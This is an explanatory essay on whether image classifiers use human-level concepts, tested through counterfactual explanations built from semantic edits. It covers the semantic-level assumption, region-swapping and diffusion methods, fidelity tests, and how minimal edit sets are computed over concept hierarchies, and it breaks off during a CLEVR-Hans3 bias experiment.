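# Do image classifiers use the same features as people? Testing them with counterfactual explanations built from semantic edits

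## What does it mean for a classifier to work at a human semantic level?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Engineers usually train it on many labeled pictures instead of writing its rules by hand, so it may pick the right label based on features that nobody chose. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to explain the outputs of such programs, want to identify those features and find out whether people would cite the same ones.

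Suppose a classifier labels dashboard-camera photographs either "Stop" or "Move", and it labels one "Stop" in which another car stands in the lane ahead. An image editor removes that car and fills the gap with empty road. A person would now say "Move", since nothing blocks the way. If the classifier also switches to "Move", it may have responded to the missing car or to something else removed with it, such as a dark patch near the centre. Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues (2025), in *V-CECE*, tried this edit on a real scene. People switched to "Move" at once, but one much-studied classifier still returned "Stop".

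### The kinds of classifier

That classifier, DenseNet-121, is a convolutional neural network. It slides small grids of numbers, called filters, across the picture, and each filter gives a high value wherever the pixels under it form a certain pattern, such as an edge at a certain angle. Further layers apply new filters to the results, so that later values depend on larger and larger regions, and the last layer turns them into one score per label. Training adjusts the numbers in the filters, example by example, until the scores favour the right labels. Spanos and colleagues used the same DenseNet-121 as Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2023) in *Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations* so that they could compare results.

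A vision transformer cuts the picture into small square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each layer updates a patch's numbers by mixing in numbers from other patches, with weights that depend on what the patches contain. Swin, the version that Spanos and colleagues tested, mixes patches within local windows that shift from layer to layer. When the training data consists only of driving pictures labeled "Stop" or "Move", it doesn't identify cars for either a transformer or a convolutional network.

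A vision-language model takes pictures and text as input and produces text. Its training has already linked the word "car" to many pictures of cars. To use it as a classifier, a researcher writes an instruction that lists the permitted labels and asks for one of them. Spanos and colleagues did this with Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in 2024 and early 2025. Because the answers can vary between runs, they asked seven times per picture and took the majority label. Their instruction explained that the label depends on whether the car has to move or stop given its surroundings, and it told the model to attend to the semantics of each class. DenseNet-121 receives no such instruction, which matters when comparing the two kinds of model.

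### Counterfactual explanations

The question about the removed car is a counterfactual one, because it is about what the label would have been if the picture had been different. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed that answers to such questions could explain automated decisions. In their example, a bank's program turns down a loan applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the explanation is that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000. In general, the explanation is that the program returned score p because certain variables had the values v1, v2 and so on, and that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v1′, v2′ and so on, with every other variable unchanged.

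Many changes could get the applicant a loan, and Wachter and colleagues prefer small ones. They use a phrase from philosophy, the "closest possible world" in which the decision is different, but add that several different explanations may help an applicant more than the single closest one. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have made the classifier give a different, specified label.

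A counterfactual explanation describes how a program's decision depends on facts outside the program. The method therefore needs only a black box, a program whose outputs we can observe without seeing inside it. The explanation also describes the program rather than the world. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a man who trusts a woman because she is a Capricorn. "If she were not a Capricorn, he would not trust her" can be a good explanation of his belief, but it doesn't support astrology.

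People already have a word for a variable like income, but a classifier receives a photograph as hundreds of thousands of pixel values. A search for the smallest change to those values that flips the label often turns up an adversarial example, a change that people don't notice or find irrelevant. People asked to correct a picture do it differently. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022), a program had mistaken a rough drawing of a helicopter for a mushroom, and the human participants corrected the drawing by adding rotor blades.

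Here, a concept is a thing or property in an image that people have a word for, such as rotor blades. A semantic edit inserts, deletes or replaces one concept. A counterfactual explanation built from semantic edits therefore reads like ordinary speech ("remove the car"), whether or not the classifier uses cars as a feature.

### The semantic-level assumption

Filandrianos, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual Edits as Counterfactual Explanations*, start from a collection in which every image x comes with a set of concepts C(x), for example {car, road, building, person}. They point out that these concepts are independent of the features the classifier takes in. The classifier receives the pixels and never the set. An explanation in terms of the set therefore needs something to connect the two, and the connection is an assumption about the classifier. Write f(x) for the label that it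 gives to image x. The semantic-level assumption holds that there is some rule g, which takes sets of concepts to labels, such that

f(x) = g(C(x)) for every image x.

A classifier works at a human semantic level if its label depends on the picture only through the concepts people would name in it. If the light, the film grain or the exact grey of the asphalt changes but those concepts don't, the label must stay the same.

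So two images with the same concepts must get the same label, because if C(x) = C(y), the rule g receives the same set both times. Conversely, if a classifier always gives the same label to images with the same concepts, we can define g as the rule that maps each set of concepts to that label. The assumption is therefore equivalent to the prediction that images with the same concepts get the same label, and a single pair with the same concepts but different labels refutes it.

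The assumption also predicts what happens to an edited picture. Let x be a photograph with the label "Stop" and y another photograph with the label "Move". The edit set is the cheapest collection of semantic edits that turns C(x) into C(y). Suppose an editor carries out all of them in x and produces a new picture x′, so that C(x′) = C(y). Then

f(x′) = g(C(x′)) = g(C(y)) = f(y) = "Move".

A full edit set must flip the label. Spanos and colleagues describe this as a guarantee, but it depends on two assumptions. The chain of equalities uses the semantic-level assumption twice, once for x′ and once for y, and it also assumes that the editor changed only the intended concepts. Without the semantic-level assumption, we could not infer the label of x′, because the classifier has never labelled that image. We can therefore test the assumption by making the edits and running the classifier on the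 result. If the label doesn't flip, that is evidence that the assumption is false or that the editor didn't make exactly the intended changes.

The strength of the assumption depends on what C(x) contains. *Structure Your Data* (Dimitriou, Lymperaiou et al., 2024) gives the example of a cyclist who is not wearing the helmet that appears in the picture. A plain set contains "man", "bike" and "helmet" whether or not he is wearing the helmet, although a person sorting riders into safe and unsafe would put the two cases in different classes. A plain set is also the same for one cyclist and a crowd of cyclists. The paper therefore replaces the set with a graph, in which each object is a separate node and relations such as "wearing" connect the nodes.

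The driving scene has the same weakness. If there are also cars parked along the kerb, deleting the one car that blocks the lane leaves "car" in the plain set. C(x) does not change, yet people switch from "Stop" to "Move", so people fail the semantic-level assumption under that choice of C. Recording every visible detail in C(x) would not fix this, because the assumption would then be true of any classifier. The assumption is informative only if C(x) contains what people would mention when they justify the label and little more.

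The assumption also falls short of "human semantic level" because the formula doesn't specify the rule g. A classifier that returned "Stop" for every picture containing a tree would satisfy the assumption, but no human driver would recognise its rule. If h is the rule people use, a classifier works at a human semantic level to the extent that its label depends on concepts and its g resembles h.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2020) provide some evidence about h in *Explainable Object-induced Action Decision for Autonomous Vehicles*. They had online workers label 22,924 short driving clips with the actions open to the driver and the reasons for them, chosen from a list of 21. The listed reasons for stopping or slowing down are a traffic light, a traffic sign, or an obstacle such as a car, a person or a rider. An average image contains about eight pedestrians and twelve vehicles, but only a few of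 these objects affect the decision. Xu and colleagues observe that most drivers pay little attention to parked cars or to pedestrians on the pavement. The human rule is thus very sensitive to one or two things in the picture and insensitive to most of the others. This suggests comparing g with h by making the edits one at a time and noting after which edit the person's label flips and after which edit the classifier's does.

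### Responding, representing and reasoning

Talk of a classifier that "understands" cars tends to run three claims together. The most modest is that the classifier responds to the same features as people. This is a claim about inputs and outputs, and researchers can measure it. *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)* (2019) describes one way: a generative network produces pairs of images that differ in a single concept c, and the effect of c is

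average of [ s(image with c) − s(image without c) ],

where s is the classifier's score for the label in question. If the score for "Stop" hardly moves as the car comes and goes, the classifier is not responding to the car in those images.

A classifier can respond correctly to cars without representing them as people do, that is, without having an internal state that is active only for cars. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) discusses driving programs in which a neural network first predicts named concepts, such as "pedestrian" and "red light", and a logical rule then stops the car if either is present. Because the rule treats the two concepts alike, nothing in training prevents the network from predicting "red light" whenever a pedestrian appears, and the car still stops every time it should.

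If the pedestrian is edited out of a scene without traffic lights, this program changes from stopping to driving, as a person would. It passes the edit test even though one of its concepts is faulty. The fault shows only when the rule changes. Marconato and colleagues add an exception for emergencies, in which the car may proceed as long as no pedestrian is on the street. The program registers the pedestrian as a red light, detects no pedestrian, and drives on.

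Those programs at least have named slots. In an ordinary network, one would have to search the hidden units, the numbers that the middle layers compute, for any that match a human concept. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, suggest that a unit means "whiskers" to the degree that its activity reliably goes with whiskers. By that measure, they found mixed evidence that units match human concepts. Chris Olah and colleagues had described one unit that responded to several kinds of sports ball, which is close to a human category, and another that responded to cats, foxes and cars.

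The strongest claim is that the classifier reasons with concepts, for example by inferring that it should stop because a car is in the lane and one cannot drive through a car. Edit tests cannot establish this. A program could recognise the concepts in an image and then look up the label most people would choose in a table covering every possible set of concepts. It would satisfy f(x) = g(C(x)) with a human g and pass every edit test without inferring anything. The conference slides for *V-CECE* include the question of whether models "reason at a human-semantic level", but the experiment records which label the classifier returns after each edit, which is direct evidence only of whether it responds to the same features as people. Failed tests are limited in the same way, since a network that still returns "Stop" once the car is gone may contain an excellent representation of cars that its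 last layer doesn't use.

### Two questions about an explanation

Spanos and colleagues divide the task of explaining a classifier into two questions. Can its decisions be explained in human concepts at all? If they can, which smallest edits actually change its label? (They also phrase the opening question as whether human and neural perspectives differ, which is awkward, since a yes to that wording is a no to the other. Only the version about explanation leads on to the search for edits.)

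*V-CECE* criticises earlier work for going straight to the search. It names *Choose your Data Wisely* (2023) and *Structure Your Data* as methods that assume a human-like grasp of semantics without offering evidence for it. Four of the five people who wrote *Structure Your Data* also wrote *V-CECE*, so this is partly self-criticism. The criticism is reasonable, because the calculation returns an answer whether or not the classifier uses the concepts being edited. It needs only the concepts in two existing photographs and the labels the classifier gave them. Even if the classifier reacts only to a picture's average brightness, the calculation will still produce a sensible-looking list, such as "remove the car, add a tree". The list correctly describes how the two photographs differ, but it doesn't show that the car or the tree affected the label.

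There is some evidence that classifiers work at this level. Dimitriou and colleagues showed volunteers only the concept graphs and the edits, without any pictures, and report that the volunteers learned to predict the classifier's labels well. The labels must therefore have correlated fairly well with the concepts. But the predictions were about unedited photographs, where a bed comes with the texture of bedding and a car with the sheen of paint and glass. A classifier that responded only to those textures would have been about as predictable. To separate a concept from what usually accompanies it, someone has to edit the picture and run the classifier again.

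## Why is a change that flips the label not always an explanation?

Editing a picture alters thousands of pixels at once, so if the classifier's label changes, the cause may be pixels that have little to do with our description of the edit. The problem is older than semantic edits, and Browne and Swift trace it to the definition of a counterfactual explanation.

### One calculation, two names

Let x be the original input and y′ the label we want instead of the classifier's label f(x). A counterfactual explanation, as Wachter and colleagues define it, is a solution to this problem:

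minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) = y′, where y′ ≠ f(x).

Here x′ is the altered input and d measures its distance from x. For the refused loan applicant, x is a short list of facts, and the solution is the same list with a higher income. If x is a photograph, the solution tends to be an adversarial example, often one that the classifier mislabels with high confidence. Researchers had used this calculation to produce adversarial examples since 2014, before anyone proposed using it to explain decisions to the public. Browne and Swift ask how the same procedure can produce both adversarial examples and explanations.

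Wachter and colleagues knew about the overlap and blamed it partly on the choice of distance. The first paper on adversarial examples used the Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. Changing 10,000 pixel values by 1 each then gives a distance of √10,000 = 100, the same as changing one value by 100, so changes spread over many pixels add little distance. Wachter and colleagues preferred to add up the absolute changes, each divided by how much that variable usually varies. If the divisors are all 1, the spread-out change gives a distance of 10,000 and the single change still gives 100, so minimising this distance favours changing few variables.

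Browne and Swift agree that people follow short lists of changes more easily, but they use the one-pixel attack to show that a short list isn't always an explanation. Su and colleagues changed a single pixel in each picture, and in most cases the classifier then gave a wrong label. No change could involve fewer pixels, and the altered pixel is visible, but "this would have been a car if that pixel had been redder" doesn't explain why the classifier chose its label.

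Wachter and colleagues also argued that adversarial pictures lie outside the space of real images, so they don't describe a "possible world". Browne and Swift agree that such specific noise would rarely arise by chance. But people manipulate images all the time, and other researchers have shown that adversarial pictures can exist in the physical world by printing them, photographing the prints with poor cameras and still fooling the classifier.

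Browne and Swift conclude that whether a change that flips the label counts as an explanation depends on what the changed dimensions mean to people. A loan applicant knows what income is and can dispute its use. The redness of one pixel means nothing to her, and anything she would mention in a photograph, such as a car in the lane, is spread over thousands of pixels in a pattern that varies from picture to picture. A change can be meaningful and still reveal an unacceptable basis for a decision. If a hiring program would have accepted a rejected applicant had they been of another race, that fact explains the rejection and is also a reason to overturn it.

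On this view, we can explain an image classifier only if its inputs already have meanings or we know what its hidden units mean. Browne and Swift imagine explaining that an image labelled "building" would have been labelled "car" if the activation of a unit that usually responds to hubcaps had risen from 0.32 to 0.87.

### Does it matter whether the new label is right?

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, accepts that the same calculation finds counterfactuals and adversarial examples, but denies that the two are always the same. If a classifier is never wrong, the smallest change that turns its "3" into a "9" produces a digit that really is a 9, so the classifier has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples. Freiesleben therefore defines an adversarial example as a nearby input that gets a new, wrong label. A counterfactual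 is the closest input with a different label, whether that label is right or wrong.

A counterfactual explanation should use the closest input that gets a different label, because this excludes changes that don't affect the label. Suppose a bank's program denies a woman a loan but would have approved it if her salary were higher. If the bank shows her a man with that higher salary who got a loan, she could reasonably conclude that gender affected the decision, even though it didn't.

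Freiesleben disagrees with Browne and Swift, pointing out that people also attack programs through meaningful variables. For example, an applicant could fool a bank's program into granting a loan by falsely reporting two extra pets. Browne and Swift could reply that "with two more pets you would have got the loan" explains the program very well, because it reveals a silly rule. The change is understandable, which is Browne and Swift's test for an explanation, but the new label is wrong, which is Freiesleben's test for an attack.

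They disagree less about the cause. Freiesleben notes that training pictures cover only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel arrays, and that those from different classes lie far apart. So the nearest input with another label probably lies where the classifier has had no training and its labels are unreliable. A better distance measure might not help, because adversarial pictures look almost identical to the originals, so any sensible measure would rate them as close. Freiesleben suspects that the classifiers haven't learned the robust concepts people use to tell objects apart.

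Neither account handles the removed car well. On the *V-CECE* project page, Spanos and colleagues write that the convolutional classifier kept returning "Stop" until many further edits had heavily altered the picture. They call the result an adversarial example that fits the label. This contradicts Freiesleben's definition, because the road is clear and "Move" is correct. Browne and Swift's criterion doesn't exclude the result as an explanation either, because each edit had a meaningful name. Both accounts lack a condition that the thing named in the explanation must be what changed the classifier's label. Most of the image methods below try to make the change meaningful to people, which is easier.

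### Swapping regions between photographs

One way to keep meaningless noise out is to allow only material from real photographs. Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, take the original picture x and a donor picture z that already has the target label, and copy pieces of z into x until the label flips. They make the swaps inside the network. At its last convolutional layer, their bird classifier describes each photograph as a 7 × 7 grid of cells with 512 numbers per cell. If F(x) and F(z) are the two grids, the edited grid is

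F* = (1 − a) ∘ F(x) + a ∘ P F(z),

where a has a 1 for every cell to replace and a 0 for every cell to keep, P rearranges the donor's cells so that any of them can go anywhere, and ∘ multiplies cell by cell. With 49 cells in each grid, there are 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible single swaps. The program picks the swap that most raises the target score, then repeats the search until the label changes. This took 5.3 swaps on average between similar species and 7.4 between random ones.

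The chosen cells lay on the bird 97% of the time, and usually near an annotated body part such as the neck or a wing. Goyal and colleagues infer that the network had probably learned to detect these parts without being taught to. However, the two swapped cells showed the same part only 20% of the time. In one example the program replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs, whereas a birdwatcher would compare beak with beak. Such a flip shows that the label depends on the contents of those cells, but not that the classifier treats them as a head or as legs.

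Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, added a term that rewards swapping like for like. In their test on bird photographs, the Same-KP score, the share of swaps that show the same annotated part in both pictures, rose from 8.3% with Goyal and colleagues' method to 35.3%. The average number of swaps fell from 5.5 to 3.9. (The starting score is below 20% perhaps because they chose the pairs of species differently.)

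With one donor picture, the like-for-like term raised Same-KP to 22.0% but increased the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. The overall reduction in swaps came from letting the program choose among several donors. So for this classifier, the smallest set of swaps that changed the label often included parts that didn't match.

The knowledge of parts also came from outside the classifier. Vandenhende and colleagues used a separate network, trained without labels, to judge which cells match. When they used the bird classifier's own features instead, Same-KP reached only 10.1%. They attribute this to the classifier having to separate one kind of beak from another, which keeps it from grouping beaks together. They call their explanations faithful because the separate network never alters the classifier's scores. Every flip is real, but the separate network helps choose which flips the reader sees.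 A beak-for-beak swap shows that changing the beak can flip the label, but not that the classifier compares beaks.

Vandenhende and colleagues also used the swaps to teach people to tell bird species apart. Learners scored 80.5% with their explanations and 76.7% with those of Goyal and colleagues. This is evidence that the swaps show real differences between birds, but it is only indirect evidence about the classifier.

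Matched cells can also show similar background, so *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Zhang, Yin and Lee, 2025) restricts the swaps to the animal's outline. Its Same-KP score on the same birds and network is 36.5%, so nearly two thirds of the swaps still fail to pair an annotated part with its counterpart.

### Letting a diffusion model draw the change

A program can also generate new image content instead of copying it from a donor. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (2022) explains that this requires either a robust classifier, which is trained to resist adversarial examples, or a generative model that keeps the pictures realistic. Many recent methods use a diffusion model, a network that turns noise into a picture in many small steps. The program adds noise to the original photograph, then uses the model to remove it. At each step,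 the program shifts the picture slightly along the classifier's gradient, the direction in pixel space that most increases the target score. This is a white-box method because computing the gradient requires access to the classifier's weights.

The diffusion model alone doesn't prevent adversarial solutions. In *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (DVCE), Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022) used an ordinary Swin transformer to guide a picture of a ladybird towards "weevil". The picture hardly changed, yet Swin's confidence in "weevil" reached 0.99.

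They solved this by adding a second, robust classifier. If its gradient points more than 30 degrees away from Swin's, the program steps in a direction exactly 30 degrees from Swin's gradient, tilted towards the robust one. A step of length 1 then moves cos 30° ≈ 0.87 along Swin's gradient and sin 30° = 0.5 at right angles to it, in a direction set by the robust classifier. The step still raises Swin's score, and the result now looks like a weevil.

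But Swin had already returned "weevil" for a nearly invisible change. The visible weevil features appeared only when the robust classifier contributed to the steps, so they may reflect that classifier more than Swin. The picture shows that those features, together with whatever else changed, are enough for Swin to return "weevil", but not that Swin relies on them.

In one study, 20 participants found the changes meaningful in 62.0% of DVCE's pictures, compared with 48.4% and 38.7% for two earlier methods. The pictures were made for a robust classifier, and the ratings measure whether an explanation is plausible rather than whether it is faithful to the classifier.

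Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie tried to filter adversarial directions out of the gradient without a second classifier. Their method, ACE, passes the gradient through the diffusion model's noising and denoising steps, then restores the original pixels in some regions, according to *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025). A flip obtained this way shows that a realistic-looking change was enough to change the label, but the change can still reflect a quirk of the classifier that no person would care about.

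TIME, a black-box method by the same three researchers, doesn't use the classifier's gradients. It adds a new "word" for each label to the vocabulary of Stable Diffusion, a model that generates pictures from text. It learns each word from pictures that the classifier gave that label, then regenerates the original picture, replacing the original label's word with the target label's.

A word learned from pictures of a class can pick up anything those pictures have in common. If "Stop" pictures tend to be darker and more urban, the word may make a scene darker and more urban, whether or not the classifier uses either property. If the label flips, something the word changed mattered, but we don't know which part. The label may also stay the same, which means that the typical look of the class, as Stable Diffusion learned and rendered it, wasn't enough to flip it.

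### Limiting where the change may happen

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier method that could change any part of an image. To turn a jay into a bulbul, the method changed the bird's head and feathers, the texture of the branch and even the copyright caption. The label flipped, but any of these changes could have been as irrelevant to the flip as the applicant's gender.

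Their own method repaints only a chosen region. If R has a 1 for each pixel inside the region and a 0 for each pixel outside, the new picture x′ must satisfy

(1 − R) ∘ x′ = (1 − R) ∘ x,

so nothing outside the region changes. If the program repaints only the head and the label flips, the cause must lie in the new head pixels. Sobieski and colleagues say that one can state this with certainty, and about the location they are right. What it was about those pixels remains open, since the new head differs from the old one in shape, colour, texture and possibly in patterns that people can't see.

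In one experiment, Sobieski and colleagues placed free-form regions covering 10–20% of the picture at random, often missing the pixels that mattered most to the classifier. Their method still flipped the label in 87.6% of attempts between zebras and sorrel horses, 96.6% between cheetahs and cougars, and 96.9% between two breeds of cat. They present this as versatility, but it also suggests that a program can flip the label by editing almost any part of the picture. A flip from editing the head is therefore poor evidence that the classifier relies on heads. To test that, one would have to compare how large a change each region needs.

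They also acknowledge that the method can't reveal changes in how objects relate to each other, such as a car's position relative to the lane.

*Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Compositional Generative Models* (2026) tries to edit objects directly. It divides a picture into "slots" for objects and uses the classifier's gradient to change a whole object or a part of one. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026) builds the classifier into the diffusion model through a layer of human-interpretable concepts. This makes concepts part of that classifier's calculation, but the method can't be used to test whether an existing network such as DenseNet-121 uses concepts.

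### Criteria beyond the flip

Bender and colleagues argue that the field has focused too much on realistic pictures and small changes. They take three other requirements from 1993 work on expert systems. Fidelity means that a plausible change gets a strong response that reflects the classifier's general behaviour rather than a local quirk. Classifiers have such quirks even among realistic images. Understandability means that only a few features change. Sufficiency means that the user gets several different counterfactuals, since a classifier may rely on several features.

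To test fidelity, Bender and colleagues train a copy that imitates the classifier but starts from different random weights. A change that exploits the original's exact weights should fail to flip the copy's label. The table gives their results for a convolutional network that labels photographs of faces. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of pictures whose label flipped, and the second is the percentage of those flips that also occurred in the copy. DiME and FastDiME are other gradient-guided diffusion methods, and SCE is their own method.

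| Method | Smiling | Blond | Smiling, with added tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 99.0 / 98.0 | 51.0 / 80.4 | 34.0 / 55.9 |
| DiME | 100.0 / 91.0 | 92.0 / 64.1 | 88.5 / 12.4 |
| FastDiME | 100.0 / 78.0 | 75.0 / 52.3 | 57.5 / 14.8 |
| SCE | 81.0 / 92.6 | 91.0 / 97.8 | 94.0 / 100.0 |

For the last column, they added a mark resembling a copyright tag that was correlated with smiling in the training pictures. DiME flipped 88.5% of the labels, but the copy confirmed only 12.4% of those flips, or about 11% of all the pictures. DiME would have ranked far above ACE on success rate alone.

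SCE has an advantage in this test because it searches for changes on a smoothed copy of the classifier. But Bender and colleagues also had a simulated user retrain the classifier using each method's explanations. On pictures without the misleading correlation, errors fell by 69.6% with SCE, 37.8% with ACE and 3.0% with DiME. SCE's advantage on the copy test doesn't easily explain these results.

A confirmed flip can still reveal a rule that no person would use. In one artificial data set, the label was supposed to depend on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness was correlated with it and the network learned to use the background. SCE changed the background, and the copy confirmed 96.1% of the flips. On the face photographs, SCE could remove the label "blond" by darkening the hair, but also by altering masculine or feminine features. These are good explanations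 because people can understand them and they appear to show what the classifier uses. They also show that the classifier's label "blond" depends on features other than hair color, unlike a person's judgment.

### A blob that resembles a bus

Suppose an editor is meant to change a scene's label from "Move" to "Stop" by adding a bus, but it paints a large dark blob in the lane. Someone who expects a bus can make one out, and the classifier switches to "Stop". The switch alone doesn't show whether the classifier responded to a bus or to a shift in pixel statistics.

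The flip alone doesn't show which feature the classifier used. The blob also darkened the centre of the picture, covered the road's texture and added blurred edges, so a classifier that detects buses and one that measures brightness could both have switched. Freiesleben's definition doesn't resolve this, because an adversarial input must have an agreed label, and people may disagree about whether the blob is a bus. Bender and colleagues' copy might well confirm the flip too, if it has learned the same dependence on brightness.

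Further edits can separate the possibilities. We could scramble the blob, keeping its colours and average brightness, until nobody can see a vehicle in it. If the classifier still returns "Stop", a bus-like shape isn't necessary. We could also paint a sharp, pale bus in the same place. A classifier that responds to buses should return "Stop", while one that responds only to darkness should return "Move". Or we could shift the original blob to the kerb. People would then drive on, so a classifier that follows the human rule should return "Move". Each edit may have side effects of its own, so we would need a pattern of answers over many scenes to show convincingly that the classifier responds to buses.

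It also helps to describe the edit before running the classifier. Someone who knows the label became "Stop" is more likely to see a bus in the blob, and Sobieski and colleagues warn against this confirmation bias.

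## How is the smallest set of semantic edits computed?

Describing the edits before running the classifier requires a rule for choosing them. A group at the National Technical University of Athens has developed one over several papers. It compares a photograph with others that already have the target label, and looks for the smallest set of edits that would turn the photograph's concepts into those of one of the others. The rule works only on lists of concepts, so it needs no image editor.

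Filandrianos and colleagues describe the basic version of the method, which takes as input a classifier, a collection of photographs with a set of concepts for each, and a hierarchy that places narrow concepts under broader ones. For everyday photographs, they took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general nouns.

### The price of one edit

Their worked example has a very small hierarchy. Cat and Dog sit under Mammal, Ant sits under Insect, and Mammal and Insect both sit under Animal. Above Animal is the root, written ⊤, which stands for anything at all. The distance between two concepts is the number of links on the shortest path between them:

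- Cat → Mammal → Dog, distance 2
- Cat → Mammal → Animal → Insect → Ant, distance 4
- Cat → Mammal → Animal → ⊤, distance 3

The size of a replacement is the distance between the two concepts, so turning a cat into a dog has size 2 and turning it into an ant has size 4. Deleting a concept counts as replacing it with ⊤, and inserting one counts as replacing ⊤ with it. Inserting a cat therefore has size 3, while inserting an unspecified animal has size 1.

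Replacing a concept never takes more steps in the hierarchy than deleting it and inserting the new one, because one path between the two concepts goes up to the root and back down. Close relatives take far fewer steps. Replacing Cat with Dog takes 2, while removing the cat and adding a dog takes 3 + 3 = 6. The edit lists with the fewest total steps therefore tend to replace objects with close relatives. Filandrianos and colleagues noticed this when they ran the method on scenes of geometric shapes, where the number of objects tended to stay the same.

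These distances depend on how someone arranged the words, not on what things look like or how the classifier behaves. WordNet places canine, carnivore and feline between dog and cat, so the distance between them there is 4 instead of 2. Filandrianos and colleagues used the Python package NLTK, whose guide, *Sample usage for wordnet*, describes a similarity score based on the same shortest path.

Users can change how much each edit counts by giving some links more weight than others. *Choose your Data Wisely* also allows infinite weight for edits that nobody could carry out, such as turning "old" into "young", so the search avoids them whenever any other route exists.

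### Matching two lists

Suppose the source photograph contains {Cat, Insect} and the target contains {Animal}. One of the two source concepts can become the animal, and the other has to go:

- Replace Cat with Animal and delete Insect: 2 + 2 = 4
- Delete Cat and replace Insect with Animal: 3 + 1 = 4

(Deleting both and inserting a new animal would have a cost of 3 + 2 + 1 = 6.) The two lowest-cost options tie because each moves both concepts up to Animal and one of them on to the root. They give different explanations, and the method has no basis for choosing between them. Also, a cat is already an animal, so the cost of 2 for the first replacement may only mean that one annotator wrote "cat" and another wrote "animal".

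The same method applies to a driving scene. Let the root be Thing, with Person and Vehicle directly under it, and Car and Bicycle under Vehicle. The photograph labelled "Stop" contains {road, building, car, person}, with the car blocking the lane and the person on the pavement. A photograph labelled "Move" contains {road, building, bicycle}, with the bicycle leaning against the building. Road and building appear in both, so the edits only need to turn {car, person} into {bicycle}.

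The table gives the price of every pairing. Pairing a concept with "nothing" deletes it, and pairing "nothing" with the bicycle inserts the bicycle.

| Source | bicycle | nothing | nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| car | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| person | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| nothing | 2 | 0 | 0 |

A complete matching uses exactly one cell from each row and each column. With three rows we could try every matching, but ten concepts on each side allow 3,628,800. Filandrianos and colleagues used a faster procedure by Karp, and Spanos and colleagues used another, the Hungarian algorithm.

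The Hungarian algorithm relies on a simple fact: subtracting the same number from every cell in a row makes every complete matching cheaper by that number, so the cheapest matching stays the cheapest. Subtract 2 from the car row and 1 from the person row. The car row becomes 0, 0, 0 and the other two rows both become 2, 0, 0. Now there is a complete matching made only of zeros: car with bicycle, person with nothing, nothing with nothing. No cell is negative, so no matching can beat it, and its original price was the 3 we subtracted. (Larger tables usually need several rounds of subtraction, from columns as well as rows.)

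The edit set is therefore "replace the car with a bicycle and delete the person". If a user forbids turning cars into bicycles, that cell's value becomes infinite and the lowest total rises to 5. Another "Move" photograph may then be closer.

### Which photograph to aim for

A collection may contain thousands of photographs with the target label. *Choose your Data Wisely* and Spanos and colleagues take the one that is cheapest to reach. Filandrianos and colleagues had also taken into account how far the classifier's scores move. For photographs a and b, they define the significance of the change as

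σ(a, b) = |F(a) − F(b)| / D(a, b),

where F gives the classifier's scores and D is the price of the cheapest edit set. A step from a to b then costs 1/σ(a, b), and the explanation is the cheapest route to any photograph with the target label.

Suppose the "Stop" scene has a score of 0.1 for "Move". One candidate has an edit cost of 3 and a score of 0.6, and another has an edit cost of 4 and a score of 0.9. If we measure the change by that score alone, dividing each edit cost by the increase in score gives step costs of 3/0.5 = 6 and 4/0.8 = 5, so the method picks the second candidate. The "optimal" edits in the 2022 paper are therefore not necessarily the ones with the lowest edit cost.

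The route may also pass through other photographs. One route from "bedroom" to "computer room" starts in a room with two laptops, adds a person, and then adds two more people and two more laptops.

### Adding up edits over a collection

An explanation for one photograph may depend on its peculiarities, so Filandrianos and colleagues also count edits over a whole group, such as every photograph that contains an animal. The importance of a concept C for reaching a given label is

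importance(C) = (times the edits add C − times they remove C) / number of photographs in the group.

A replacement counts as removing one concept and adding another. Their example concerns a classifier that separates bedrooms from veterinary offices, and a group of three photographs:

| Concepts | Current label | Edits towards "veterinary office" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat, Dog | veterinary office | none |
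| Insect | bedroom | add Human, replace Insect with Cat |
| Human, Sofa | bedroom | replace Human with Cat, delete Sofa |

The edits add Cat twice and never remove it, so its importance is 2/3. Insect and Sofa each get −1/3. Human gets 1/3 − 1/3 = 0, since the edits add a human to one photograph and remove one from another. An importance of zero can mean either that the edits never involved a concept or that they added and removed it equally often.

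### A planted bias and some unplanned ones

Filandrianos and colleagues first tested whether such counts reveal anything about a classifier in a case where they knew the answer. They used CLEVR-Hans3, a set of computer-drawn scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders, divided into three classes. The first class has a large cube and a large cylinder, the second a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the third a large blue sphere and a small yellow one. In the training pictures, the large cube of the first class is always grey and the small sphere of the second is always metal. In the test pictures, the cube's colour and the sphere's material are random.

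They trained a convolutional network on these scenes. It correctly classified 99% of held-back pictures with the same planted regularities. On the test pictures, its F1 scores for the three classes were 0.27, 0.54 and 0.92. F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. The network had evidently learned the wrong rule for the first two classes.

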